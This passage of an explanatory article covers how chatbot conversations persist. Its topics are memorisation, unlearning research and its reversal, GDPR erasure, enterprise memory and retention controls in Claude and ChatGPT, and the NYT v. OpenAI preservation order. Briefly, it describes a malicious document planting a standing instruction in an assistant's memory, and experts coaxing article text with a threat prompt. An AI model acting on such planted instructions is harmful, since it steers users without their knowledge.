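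People outside the companies can't say much more than "probably", because every study described here relied on text that the researchers could obtain, and they can't obtain other people's chats. If a model did produce a passage from a private conversation, they would have nothing to compare it with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the chats and could run the test, but the help pages and policies that set out their training rules don't include a memorisation rate for chats or the share of chats that end up in a training set.

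### Ways to take a chat back out

The simplest way to remove a chat is to leave it out of future training sets, as Anthropic promises to do for conversations that a user deletes. This doesn't change existing models, but companies replace those often. If the next model is trained without the Lisbon chat, the trace disappears when the company retires the old model. But if the company builds the new model by continuing to train the old one, or by training it to imitate the old one's answers, some of what the old model learned can carry over.

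Retraining a model from scratch without the chat removes the chat's influence completely, but it means repeating a training run that can take months and a great deal of computing power. No company will do that for one user. If the chat was used only in a late stage of training, the company could go back to a copy of the model saved before that stage and repeat the rest without it. That would take less time and computing power, but still far too much to do on request.

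*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to delete data by retraining only part of a system. The company divides the data into shards, trains one small model on each, and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. If there are 20 equal shards, the Lisbon chat is in only one of them. To delete the chat, the company removes it from that shard and retrains that one model, on about 5% of the data. The other 19 models were never trained on the chat, so the removal is exact.

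The method saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. If n people ask for deletion and their chats fall into shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). Ten requests would affect about 8 shards, or 40% of the data, and a hundred would affect nearly all 20. In the researchers' experiments, the method was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image task that started from a model already trained on other images.

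A more basic problem for an assistant like ChatGPT is that language models get much of their ability from training on all the data together. Twenty models each trained on a twentieth of the data would make a much worse assistant than one trained on all of it. There is no public sign that any of the three companies splits the data this way to train its main models.

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model. One common method runs the training step in reverse on the text to be forgotten, raising the loss instead of lowering it, while continuing ordinary training on other text so that the model keeps working. This is fast, but nobody can be sure what it removed. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test called *TOFU*, which uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A model could learn about these authors only from this material, so the researchers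 could compare a model that had unlearned it with one never trained on it. None of the unlearning methods they tried came close to matching the second model.

Invented authors are a fair stand-in for private individuals, but a real request would be harder to carry out because the company needs the text of the Lisbon chat to make the model unlearn it. If the user has deleted the chat and the company has erased it as promised, the method can't be used.

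Output filters check what a model writes without changing the model itself. They are quick to add and can work well for a single name or phone number, but they also block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it came to the name "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. Filters can also miss information. A filter for the phrase "moving to Lisbon" would miss the same fact in Portuguese.

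Limiting what a model can memorise in the first place may be more promising. *VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha and McKenna of Google, describes a small model trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one passage can affect the weights and adds random noise to hide what remains. The model showed no detectable memorisation in tests, but it performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers single passages of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a fact that someone mentions in many chats.

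### Whether unlearned material comes back

If unlearning removed information, teaching the model something else afterwards should not bring it back. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by making a model unlearn a set of facts, retraining it on some of them, and asking about the others, which could not be inferred from the retrained ones. With current unlearning methods, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, so most of the information had evidently remained in the weights.

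Supposedly forgotten knowledge can sometimes return without retraining. Companies often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantization, and 83% after rounding to four bits per weight. This is probably because these methods change each weight very little. For example, if unlearning changed a hypothetical weight from 0.412 to 0.409, rounding to two decimal places would undo the change, since both values become 0.41.

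*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo the effects of leading unlearning methods. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the new training text doesn't need to contain the forgotten material. General information about Harry Potter was enough to bring back memorised passages from the books.

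The researchers in these tests could change or copy the model's weights. Ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't, so someone who only types questions would find it harder to recover an unlearned fact. But the companies keep training and compressing their own models, which could accidentally restore one. The experiments also mostly concerned books, dangerous knowledge or test facts that the model had learned well. A detail that the model barely learned from one chat might be easier to remove, but it would also be harder to confirm that the model had ever learned it.

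### What the European right to erasure requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. A person can also object to processing based on a company's legitimate interests, and the company must then erase the data unless it has overriding grounds to keep it. The right has exceptions, including for legal claims and legal duties to keep data, and European law and a US court order can conflict over what a company must keep.

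This is fairly straightforward for a chat or a saved memory. De-identified copies are harder, because under Article 11 a company that can't tell whose data it holds doesn't have to fulfill most such requests unless the person supplies information that identifies the data as theirs. A user who had kept the text of the Lisbon chat could presumably supply that.

Whether a trained model contains personal data at all is disputed. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that it does not. In its view, a language model stores fragments and the relationships between them, so people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. This position favors the companies and is consistent with OpenAI's account that its models keep no copies of their training data.

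The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, did not go that far. In *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Both assessments take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

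By that standard, the memorisation studies are legal as well as technical evidence. The model that Nasr and colleagues tested would have had trouble meeting the standard, since $200 and a simple prompt are surely means that someone might reasonably use. A company that wants to call a newer model anonymous would need to show the results of similar attacks, and only the company can run those attacks for chats.

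The opinion does accept that legitimate interest can justify training on personal data if the company needs the data and people's rights don't outweigh its interest. It mentions measures that would help the company's case, such as an unconditional right to opt out beforehand and a way for people to report that a model has memorised their data. But if a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order the company to erase the data concerned or, if lesser measures aren't enough, the model itself.

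The privacy group noyb takes a stricter view. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. A second complaint, in March 2025, was about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model, and that hiding it does not satisfy the law.

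Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the song lyrics they could reproduce. That month, in a case about an image generator, the High Court in London found that a model which stores no copies of its training images is not itself a copy. Neither ruling concerned private chats, where a claimant would first have to show that the model had memorised anything.

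So a European user who asks for the Lisbon chat to be erased can expect the company to deal with the stored text, but not to change a model. Anthropic warns in its policy that these rights are limited and that requests about its training data are complex to handle. It promises an answer within a month, or up to three months for difficult requests. A request is most likely to succeed if the user can show the model producing the personal data, because the company then can't argue that the model contains none.

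## Managing memory for an organisation

On a work or university account, the organisation decides whether the assistant may remember anything, and each member's settings apply only within those limits. The workspace administrator, whom Anthropic and OpenAI also call an owner, makes these decisions. Claude organisations also have a Primary Owner, who has the widest powers.

| | ChatGPT Business | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Team | Claude Enterprise |
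|---|---|---|---|---|
| If an owner turns memory off for everyone | ChatGPT deletes members' saved memories | OpenAI's main memory page does not specify | Entries stay, but members can't reach them | Entries stay, but members can't reach them |
| Access to memory by role | No | Yes, for supported settings | No | Yes |
| Shortest custom retention period | None listed | 90 days | None | 30 days |
| How the organisation gets members' chats | No export | Compliance API | Data export | Data export or Compliance API |
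| As of | Undated pages | May to November 2026 | April to November 2026 | April to November 2026 |

Google Workspace administrators have less to decide about memory. HelenTech reported in November 2026 that Workspace accounts don't have Gemini's memory feature. Google was still rolling the feature out at the time, so administrators may want to check the Admin console before relying on this. Employees who want Gemini to remember things may use a personal account instead, where Google's defaults for individuals apply and the employer can't control the settings.

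### Allowing memory or turning it off

Claude's memory switch for the whole organisation is under Organization settings > Capabilities and is on by default. While it is on, members manage their own memory, and an owner can't turn memory on for anyone else. New members start with memory off if the organisation was created before 31 October 2026, and on if it was created after that date. Anthropic uses the organisation's original creation date, so if a Team account created in 2025 moves to Enterprise in 2027, its new members still start with memory off.

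Sensitive topics have a separate control. Even if the owner allows them, Claude saves nothing about a member's health or religion until that member opts in.

When an owner turns memory off, Claude stops using and saving it for all members, and members can't turn it back on. Existing entries stay in storage, but members can't see or delete them while memory is off. Claude can use them again if an owner turns memory back on.

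Suppose a company turns memory off in January, when one employee has an entry about moving to the Lisbon office. The employee cancels the move in March but can't remove the entry while memory is off. In June an IT manager turns memory on again, and Claude starts suggesting flats in Lisbon.

An owner who wants memory permanently deleted should therefore ask members to choose "Reset memory" before turning off the switch. The switch also doesn't affect Claude Tag and Claude Science, which have their own memory, or some projects.

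If a ChatGPT Business workspace owner turns memory off, ChatGPT deletes members' existing saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. An owner therefore can't pause memory, for example during a week-long audit, without erasing them. If someone later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may pick up the deleted details again from old chats, which are not deleted.

Claude's design works well when an organisation turns memory off temporarily, because nobody loses their saved context. It works poorly when the organisation wants to protect its staff, because the entries remain and the people they describe can no longer delete them. Anthropic could fix most of this by letting members view and delete entries while memory is off.

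When someone joins a ChatGPT Business workspace, they can choose to merge their personal account into it. Their conversations and memories then move into the work account, and OpenAI permanently deletes the personal workspace. They can't undo the merge. New staff will probably see it as a convenience, so the administrator should explain beforehand that it would move their private chats into a workspace the employer controls. Those who decline keep the two accounts separate.

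When OpenAI deactivates a Business workspace over a missed payment, it keeps the chats and memories, and members get them back if the owner pays. Permanently deleting the workspace deletes them all.

### Giving memory to some people and not others

Administrators can use roles to give one group access to memory and deny it to another. Claude offers custom roles only on Enterprise plans, while ChatGPT offers them on Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*.

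In Claude, a member can use memory only if every level allows it. According to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*, as of November 2026, the software checks four levels in order:

1. Anthropic's own overrides, which some contracts include.
2. The organisation's switch.
3. The member's custom roles.
4. The member's own setting.

At the third level, a person has memory if any of their roles grants it, so it is easy to set up a restriction that has no effect. For example, a law firm might create a "Litigation" role without memory to exclude its litigation team. But if the litigators also belong to an "All staff" group whose role includes memory, they still have it. To exclude them, the firm has to remove memory from the "All staff" role and grant it separately to the other teams.

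Custom roles affect only members whose role is set to "Custom". Someone with the ordinary User role gets their permissions from that role, whatever groups they are in. A role set to "All capabilities" automatically gives its members every new feature, so it is a bad choice for people who handle confidential material.

ChatGPT also gives users the combined permissions of all their roles, and a rule allowing something overrides a rule denying it, according to OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025). A university that wants to give a feature to researchers but not students should leave it out of the default role and add it to a role for the research groups. A rule denying the feature to students would not block those who also work in a lab. Only workspace owners can create and assign these roles.

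### Setting a retention period

By default, Anthropic and OpenAI keep workplace chats until someone deletes them. Enterprise owners can set a shorter retention period, with a minimum of 30 days for Claude and 90 days for ChatGPT.

According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, the retention period for a chat starts from its last activity, which includes merely opening it. Each month counts as 30 days. For a memory entry, the period starts from its last update, and Claude's software deletes the entry if the period passes without another update.

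Say a company has set 90 days, and on 1 March 2027 an employee tells Claude about moving to the Lisbon office. Claude saves an entry the same day. The two records can then expire at different times:

| What happens next | Chat expires after | Memory entry expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 May | 30 May |
| The employee opens the chat again on 20 May | 18 August | 30 May |
| A different chat leads Claude to add a new flat to the entry on 10 April | 30 May | 9 July |
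| The employee deletes the chat on 2 March | Already deleted | 30 May |

In the third case, the software might remove the old line about the move before the line about the flat, since it can trim an entry. A daily process carries out the deletion, so it happens some time after these dates.

The last case is the most useful for a privacy-minded administrator, because if the employee forgets to delete the entry, only the retention period will clear it. That period keeps running even while memory is paused or switched off for the whole organisation.

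This covers memory only if the organisation has turned on what Anthropic calls the new unified Claude experience, which combines ordinary chat with Cowork. Organisations that have a retention period for chats but haven't turned on the unified experience still have Claude's older memory, whose summary changes as chats expire.

Projects are the main gap in automatic deletion. Claude keeps them indefinitely unless the owner sets a separate retention period, and a chat inside a project follows the project's period. A company that believes it deletes everything after 90 days may therefore have years of conversations in projects. Moving an ordinary chat into a project exempts it from the 90-day limit, and the project's memory lasts as long as the project does.

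Shortening the retention period is also risky because, as soon as the owner saves the change, Claude's software schedules everything older than the new period for permanent deletion. An organisation with a legal duty to keep records should export them first.

OpenAI (2026) listed control over retention in January for ChatGPT Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu, but not for Business. According to OpenAI's training material of May 2026, the minimum retention period is 90 days, and shortening the period leaves ChatGPT fewer old chats to refer to. Files in the Library follow the workspace's retention period, but some files that ChatGPT never saved there can expire after 48 hours.

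OpenAI's retention rules for workspaces mention chats and files but not saved memories, so an administrator shouldn't assume that a 90-day policy clears them.

### Who can export members' chats and memories

Owners of a Claude organisation can't view or edit a member's memory in the settings. But the organisation's data export includes memory entries along with conversations, even when memory is off, so whoever receives it can read those entries.

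Anthropic's help pages conflict on who can export an organisation's data. As of April 2026, *Export your organization's data* limited these exports to Primary Owners on Team and Enterprise plans. The Primary Owner requests the export in the organisation's settings, and Anthropic emails a download link that works for 24 hours. But according to the November page on custom roles, anyone whose role has the "Privacy" permission set to "Can manage" can run data exports too. The later page is probably right for Enterprise. If so, a privacy officer with a custom role can export everyone's chats, even though an ordinary Owner cannot, according to Anthropic's table of standard roles.

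Anyone whose role lets them manage "Identity & Access" can edit roles, including their own, so they may be able to give themselves access to members' memories. Anthropic warns that such people can expand their own access and advises reserving the permission for trusted security and IT staff. An administrator checking who could read members' memories has to count these people too.

The export leaves out chats, files and projects that members have deleted or that were removed at the end of the retention period. If the Lisbon employee deletes a chat on Monday and the Primary Owner requests an export on Tuesday, the export won't include the chat, but it will include the memory entry unless the employee deleted that too. An export from the previous Friday would contain both, and nothing the employee does in Claude can change a copy saved on the company's own drive.

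Members on Team and Enterprise plans can download their own chats only if an owner allows it, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*. Allowing this places little burden on the employer and lets staff see at least some of what the employer can see. The download leaves out the contents of files members uploaded.

ChatGPT Business has no data export. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* adds that other members don't automatically see someone's chats, and that usage statistics don't let administrators read them. However, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to OpenAI's general terms for business customers on 28 May. Previously, only end users could view their conversations within an organisation, but the new terms allow administrators to "view, access, export, and delete" them. These terms also apply to ChatGPT Business, so workspace owners may have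 a right to employees' chats even though the product gives them no tool to collect them.

### Collecting records through a Compliance API

A Compliance API lets an organisation's own software automatically request records from the assistant, usually to feed an archive or a program that looks for leaks. Both companies offer one to Enterprise customers, and OpenAI also offers its API to Edu customers.

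OpenAI's combines a log of events that nobody can edit afterwards with a report of what is in the workspace at the moment of the request. As of June 2026, OpenAI keeps the log for only 30 days, so an organisation that needs records for longer has to download them continuously and store them itself. The records include memories as well as conversations and uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, though that announcement is older and in 2026 OpenAI replaced the part that supplies conversations.

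Once a member deletes a file from the ChatGPT Library, or the file expires, the API may return a "File not found" error for it. The administrator can't get it from OpenAI's backups either. If a member uploads a client list and deletes it an hour later, the employer could have no copy unless the archiving software fetched the file in that hour.

Claude's API differs slightly in how it handles deleted chats. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, a deleted chat stays in the list with the time of its deletion, but without its name or the text of its messages. The employer can see that the Lisbon employee deleted something on 2 March, but not what it was. Administrators can also delete a chat through the API, which removes it from the list too. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* explains that only the Primary Owner can turn the API on for an Enterprise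 organisation.

Neither company's API stops members from deleting content they wrote. An organisation that has to keep records must therefore copy them before anyone deletes them, and the assistant's deletion rules don't apply to those copies. Anthropic advises developers to treat a chat as deleted when it reappears in the list with a deletion time. A company could follow that advice by deleting its own copy too, unless it has a reason to keep it. If it keeps the copy, a chat that an employee deletes from Claude stays in the company's archive for as long as the archive exists.

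### What the audit logs record

An audit log records who did what and when. Claude's is available only on Enterprise plans, and each download can cover only the past 180 days, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*. The log shows when an owner turned the organisation's memory on or off, when someone changed the retention period, and when a data export started and finished. A works council or data protection officer who wants to know how often management exports everyone's chats could ask for the export entries.

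The log doesn't record members' edits to their own memory, so if the Lisbon employee deletes the entry, the employer can't tell from the log that it existed. This protects the employee's privacy but makes some attacks harder to investigate. If a malicious document gets Claude to save an instruction such as "always recommend this supplier", and the employee deletes it, the security team has no record of the edit. Staff should therefore screenshot a suspicious entry and report it before deleting it.

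The log records when someone creates, renames or deletes a chat, often with an IP address. Anthropic says the log leaves out chat titles and content. But the published list of events includes the new name when someone renames a chat, so an employee who changes a title to "Resignation letter" may put those words in the log.

### Healthcare and other regulated workspaces

In the United States, a hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement before a supplier can handle its patients' data. OpenAI offers these agreements, but they don't cover ChatGPT's newer memory feature, which it calls improved memory. As of October 2026, the feature is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with a Regulated Workspace. Administrators can make it available to the default role or to certain custom roles. Anyone who uses it should not enter protected health information,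 the legal term for health data that can be tied to a patient.

That rule is hard to follow on a ward. A nurse who asks ChatGPT to shorten a discharge note is entering patient data, and few people will check their memory setting before each request. If a hospital has used the workspace for patient notes for a year and then turns the feature on, ChatGPT could presumably also pick up material from the notes in those old chats.

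Members can limit memory to a single project, so that chats inside the project and chats outside it can't refer to each other. This could keep a research budget separate from a staffing plan, but OpenAI says the limit doesn't bring improved memory under the BAA. The safest course is to leave improved memory off for clinical staff and grant it only to departments such as finance or facilities, after telling them about the restriction.

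Anthropic doesn't offer its current memory feature to organisations with public-sector agreements or agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If these organisations have memory at all, they have the older daily summary, which is off by default for members. The older summary may suit a hospital better because it doesn't outlast the chats.

### Incognito chats at work

An employee can't reopen an incognito chat in Claude after closing it, but the employer can still obtain it through the organisation's data export for at least 30 days, or longer if the organisation has set a longer retention period. In 2025 an Anthropic spokesperson told VentureBeat that the chats were kept for 30 days for safety and legal reasons.

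According to OpenAI, eligible ChatGPT Enterprise customers can collect temporary chats through the Compliance API for 30 days, even if the workspace has a different retention period. Archiving software that copies the chats in that time could keep them for years.

Employers have good reasons to want these records. A bank may have to show a regulator what its traders wrote, and a company that suspects someone of leaking designs needs to be able to read that person's chats. If incognito chats were left out of the records, anyone who meant to misuse the assistant would use them.

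The employee's side of the argument is mostly about the name "incognito". People have learned from web browsers that it means leaving no trace, at least on the device in front of them. Someone who picks that mode at work probably does so because the subject is private, such as a pregnancy, a complaint about a manager or an offer from a competitor. The label therefore encourages employees to use the mode for the conversations they would least want in a file on the employer's drive.

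Anthropic tells members about this when their account is set up. Its *Who owns and manages the data of my team* repeats that information, including that the Primary Owner can request their conversations and uploaded files. But few people will remember the notice when they start an incognito chat a year later. A notice in the chat itself would work better, and there may already be one. A post on a personal blog, *Claude Enterprise privacy turns into an admin setting*, quotes this warning from the incognito screen: "Chat history is still visible to your admin."

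The need for records justifies keeping incognito chats but not reading them freely. An employer can keep records and still protect employees' privacy by limiting who may run exports, requiring a stated reason, and searching as narrowly as the tools allow. On Claude Enterprise, the Compliance API can list the chats of between one and ten named people, so an inquiry into one salesperson need not expose a colleague's questions about a divorce. Team customers have only the data export, which covers the whole organisation. Anthropic's documentation for the API's chat functions doesn't mention incognito chats, so an Enterprise investigator who needs them may have to use the full export as well.

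Employees can keep private questions out of their employer's export by asking them from a personal account on their own phone. They should leave out client names and company documents, because the training defaults for personal accounts apply there.

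## When a court forbids deletion: The New York Times v. OpenAI

OpenAI's 30-day limit on keeping deleted chats has an exception for legal duties, and in 2025 that exception applied to every personal ChatGPT account. From 13 May to 26 September, a preservation order from a federal court in New York barred OpenAI from erasing conversations that users had deleted. If someone deleted the Lisbon chat that June, it disappeared from their history as usual, but OpenAI had to keep the text. Normal deletion has since resumed, but as far as the public record shows, OpenAI still has to preserve much of what it set aside in those months.

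The order came out of the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting and other publishers brought similar suits, and the court calls the group the News Plaintiffs. They claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces articles for people who would otherwise have to pay for them. The output logs are evidence for the second claim because they record what ChatGPT wrote to its users.

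OpenAI and the publishers disagreed about whether the duty to preserve evidence during a lawsuit covered chats that users had deleted. In January 2024, the Times asked OpenAI to preserve its models' output. OpenAI replied in February that keeping every ChatGPT conversation indefinitely would be inappropriate and infeasible. According to a later brief by OpenAI (2025), the publishers then raised no objection for ten months.

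### How a refusal became an order

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides the disputes about evidence. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, can overturn one of Wang's decisions only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law.

In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. Wang refused, but asked at the hearing whether OpenAI could set the deleted chats apart or anonymise them, and whether any law prevented this or OpenAI just didn't want to do it. OpenAI's lawyers cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world.

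The publishers renewed their request in May with a letter accusing OpenAI of deleting large batches of data in response to events in the lawsuit. OpenAI denies this and says it only followed its normal practices. The publishers had noticed a rise in deletions, but OpenAI's explanation for it is blacked out in the public documents. Wang issued the order the day after the letter appeared on the docket, before OpenAI had answered it.

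Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, until the court decided otherwise. This applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang noted that OpenAI had still not indicated whether it would set deleted chats aside without an order, and that the publishers' letter suggested there were a great many such chats.

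### Why deleted chats might matter

OpenAI already had tens of billions of conversations that nobody had deleted. Both sides expected to study a sample, so it isn't obvious why the publishers also needed the deleted ones.

In January, Wang had described the worry that people who found a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete those chats. If many people did this, a sample of the remaining chats would contain too few examples of copying.

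In an invented example, 100 of every million chats reproduce a news article, and users delete half of those but only 10% of other chats. About 900,000 chats remain, of which 50 reproduce an article. A sample of the remaining chats would suggest a rate of about 56 per million, when the true rate was 100. If users deleted both kinds equally often, the sample would be accurate and the deleted chats would add nothing. The dispute therefore depended on how often users delete each kind of chat, which neither side had measured.

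In a letter of 14 May, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, calling the theory speculation. It wrote that it could no longer honour a request to delete a conversation about a relative's health or immigration status. Wang (2025) refused in a second *Order* on 16 May because OpenAI had not dealt with the paywall example. Wang also treated OpenAI's ability to comply as settled, since the company had written that it was already taking steps to do so. The judge left open whether the burden was proportionate and invited both sides to suggest limits, or a way to check whether deleted chats differed from the rest.

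OpenAI took its objection to Stein on 3 June. It argued that the publishers had no evidence that users were deleting chats to hide what they had done, or that ordinary users were getting articles out of ChatGPT. It wrote that the publishers' experts had resorted to absurd tactics, including threatening to murder a kitten unless the model completed articles word for word. It also argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims.

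The publishers responded to the point about evidence by arguing that, after they sued, OpenAI added filters that made it harder to get their articles out of ChatGPT, MediaPost reported. If so, tests run in 2025 are weak evidence of what users could get in 2023.

Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), the judge called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is a low bar, since the publishers only had to show that the inference was reasonable, not that anyone had actually done this.

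The people whose chats were at stake had almost no say. One person who objected to "overreaching into the private affairs of third parties" asked to join the case, but Wang denied the motion on procedural grounds. This left OpenAI to argue for its users' privacy, although the company also had its own reasons to keep evidence from the publishers.

### Which accounts and records the order covered

According to OpenAI's June brief, the order affected ChatGPT on the Free, Plus and Pro plans and the API, through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. API customers can't pick out individual logs to delete, so the paywall theory hardly fits them, but Wang left the API under the order. OpenAI presumably had no stored logs to preserve for API customers who had arranged for it to retain nothing.

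The brief does not list ChatGPT Enterprise among the affected services. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told the court that it does not possess or control Enterprise customers' logs. The brief doesn't mention the Team plan for smaller workplaces either, but that doesn't prove Team customers were exempt.

OpenAI ended up having to keep less than Wang's wording required. According to OpenAI, the judge later limited the duty to what the company had managed to preserve so far, which was the text of prompts and replies. That would exclude images and voice recordings. The order covers temporary chats on personal accounts, since OpenAI would otherwise have deleted them within 30 days.

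It is less clear whether the order covered ChatGPT's memory store, because neither of Wang's May orders mentions memory. A saved memory is neither a prompt nor a reply, so on an ordinary reading OpenAI could keep erasing memories when users deleted them.

A memory's text could still survive in a log. The chats that Dash and colleagues studied included the text of memories saved during them. If OpenAI's logs include it too, preserving a chat also preserved any memory saved in it. Any reply that used the memory would also contain the remembered fact. A user who deleted the Lisbon chat and the memory made from it that summer may therefore have removed the fact from everything ChatGPT could use, but not from OpenAI's servers.

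ChatGPT writes memory summaries in the background instead of during a chat, so the order probably didn't cover a detail that existed only in a summary and never came up in a reply.

### What the October agreement ended

The two sides settled this part of the dispute in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. It has four main terms:

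1. OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete ended as of 26 September 2025.
2. OpenAI must go on preserving the logs it had already set aside before that date, except those of user requests made from within the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
3. OpenAI must also go on preserving logs from accounts associated with certain internet domains, wherever the requests were made, and discuss in good faith any further domains the publishers propose.
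4. Both sides keep their general duties to preserve evidence, and either can ask the court for more.

For an ordinary user outside Europe, the result depends on when they deleted the chat.

| Chat deleted | What OpenAI had to do with it |
|---|---|
| Before mid-April 2025 | Nothing new; OpenAI should already have erased it when the order came |
| Mid-April to 12 May 2025 | Keep it, if it was still on the servers on 13 May |
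| 13 May to late August 2025 | Set it aside and keep it |
| Late August to 25 September 2025 | Keep it, if OpenAI had set it aside before 26 September |
| From 26 September 2025 | Erase it on the normal schedule |

The fourth row is uncertain because the agreement doesn't define when a log counts as set aside. OpenAI may have moved a chat as soon as the user deleted it, or only when its 30 days were up.

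The European exception depends on where the user was when they sent a request, not on their citizenship or home address. It covers an American who used ChatGPT on holiday in Lisbon but not a Portuguese student who used it in Boston. Because the agreement refers to requests rather than accounts, the exception may cover only part of a conversation that someone began in Boston and finished in Lisbon.

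The domain list has about 90 entries. Most appear to be small news sites and aggregators, though it also includes the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald and the social network Parler. The agreement gives no reason for the choice, but the publishers presumably suspect that people at these sites used ChatGPT to rework the publishers' articles. The exception for the United Kingdom doesn't protect an editor at either of the two Liverpool sites on the list, because the third term overrides it. If staff at a listed site use company email addresses for ChatGPT, their private questions are presumably still preserved too.

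OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, its running account of the case, that it fought the demand and "restored our users' control over their private chats". That is true of chats deleted since 26 September 2025. OpenAI doesn't mention on the page that the older ones stay in storage.

The agreement sets no date for erasing the set-aside chats. The case was still going in September 2026, when OpenAI asked for a ruling without a trial (*Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026). Unless the two sides agree otherwise, OpenAI will probably have to keep the chats until the lawsuit and any appeals are over.

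### The conflict with European law

For about four and a half months, a court order required OpenAI to keep chats that European users in many cases had a right to have erased. The GDPR allows a company to refuse erasure if EU or member state law requires it to keep the data, but an order from a New York judge doesn't meet that condition.

Another exception covers data that is necessary "for the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". It is not limited to claims in European courts, so OpenAI could have relied on it. But OpenAI was telling the New York court that the deleted chats would serve no useful purpose in the case, so it could hardly have told a European regulator that keeping all of them was necessary.

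OpenAI could have answered that necessity depends on what the court demands, whatever the company thinks of the evidence. That argument seems reasonable for records the judge has specifically identified as relevant. It is weaker when applied to every deleted chat in Europe, since the publishers themselves expected very few to matter.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although a company may have other legal grounds for the transfer. But in a 1987 case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court accepted that American judges can order a party to produce evidence even if doing so breaks a foreign law, though they should consider the foreign country's interests.

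Wang's two May orders contain no such weighing. They mention privacy laws only in general terms, mostly in OpenAI's words. That was partly OpenAI's fault. Wang had asked in January for the legal reason OpenAI couldn't keep the data, and its letter of 14 May referred to "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" without naming a law. The list of authorities in its June brief contains American cases and rules, news articles and OpenAI's web pages, but no European statute. OpenAI may have thought an argument based on European law would fail, or may not have wanted to put in writing that complying would break that law.

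The October agreement removed most of the conflict by releasing OpenAI from the duty to keep the European logs. It didn't order OpenAI to erase them, leaving that to the company's own policies and European law. The conflict remains for accounts tied to the listed domains, because the American duty to keep logs still applies to them in Europe.

### Handing logs over to the publishers

A preservation order only requires a company to keep data, while a disclosure order requires it to give data to the other side. The two orders in this case concerned largely different chats, though people often confuse them.

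OpenAI says that in May 2025 the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later sought a sample of 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and wanted to provide only the relevant chats. In early November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million in de-identified form.

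OpenAI fought this until January. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called its concern for privacy "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. In December, OpenAI (2025) told Stein that the disclosure was too large to satisfy the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate. Wang was also unconvinced by OpenAI, and said it would not have spent time and money de-identifying 20 million chats if it had never meant to produce them.

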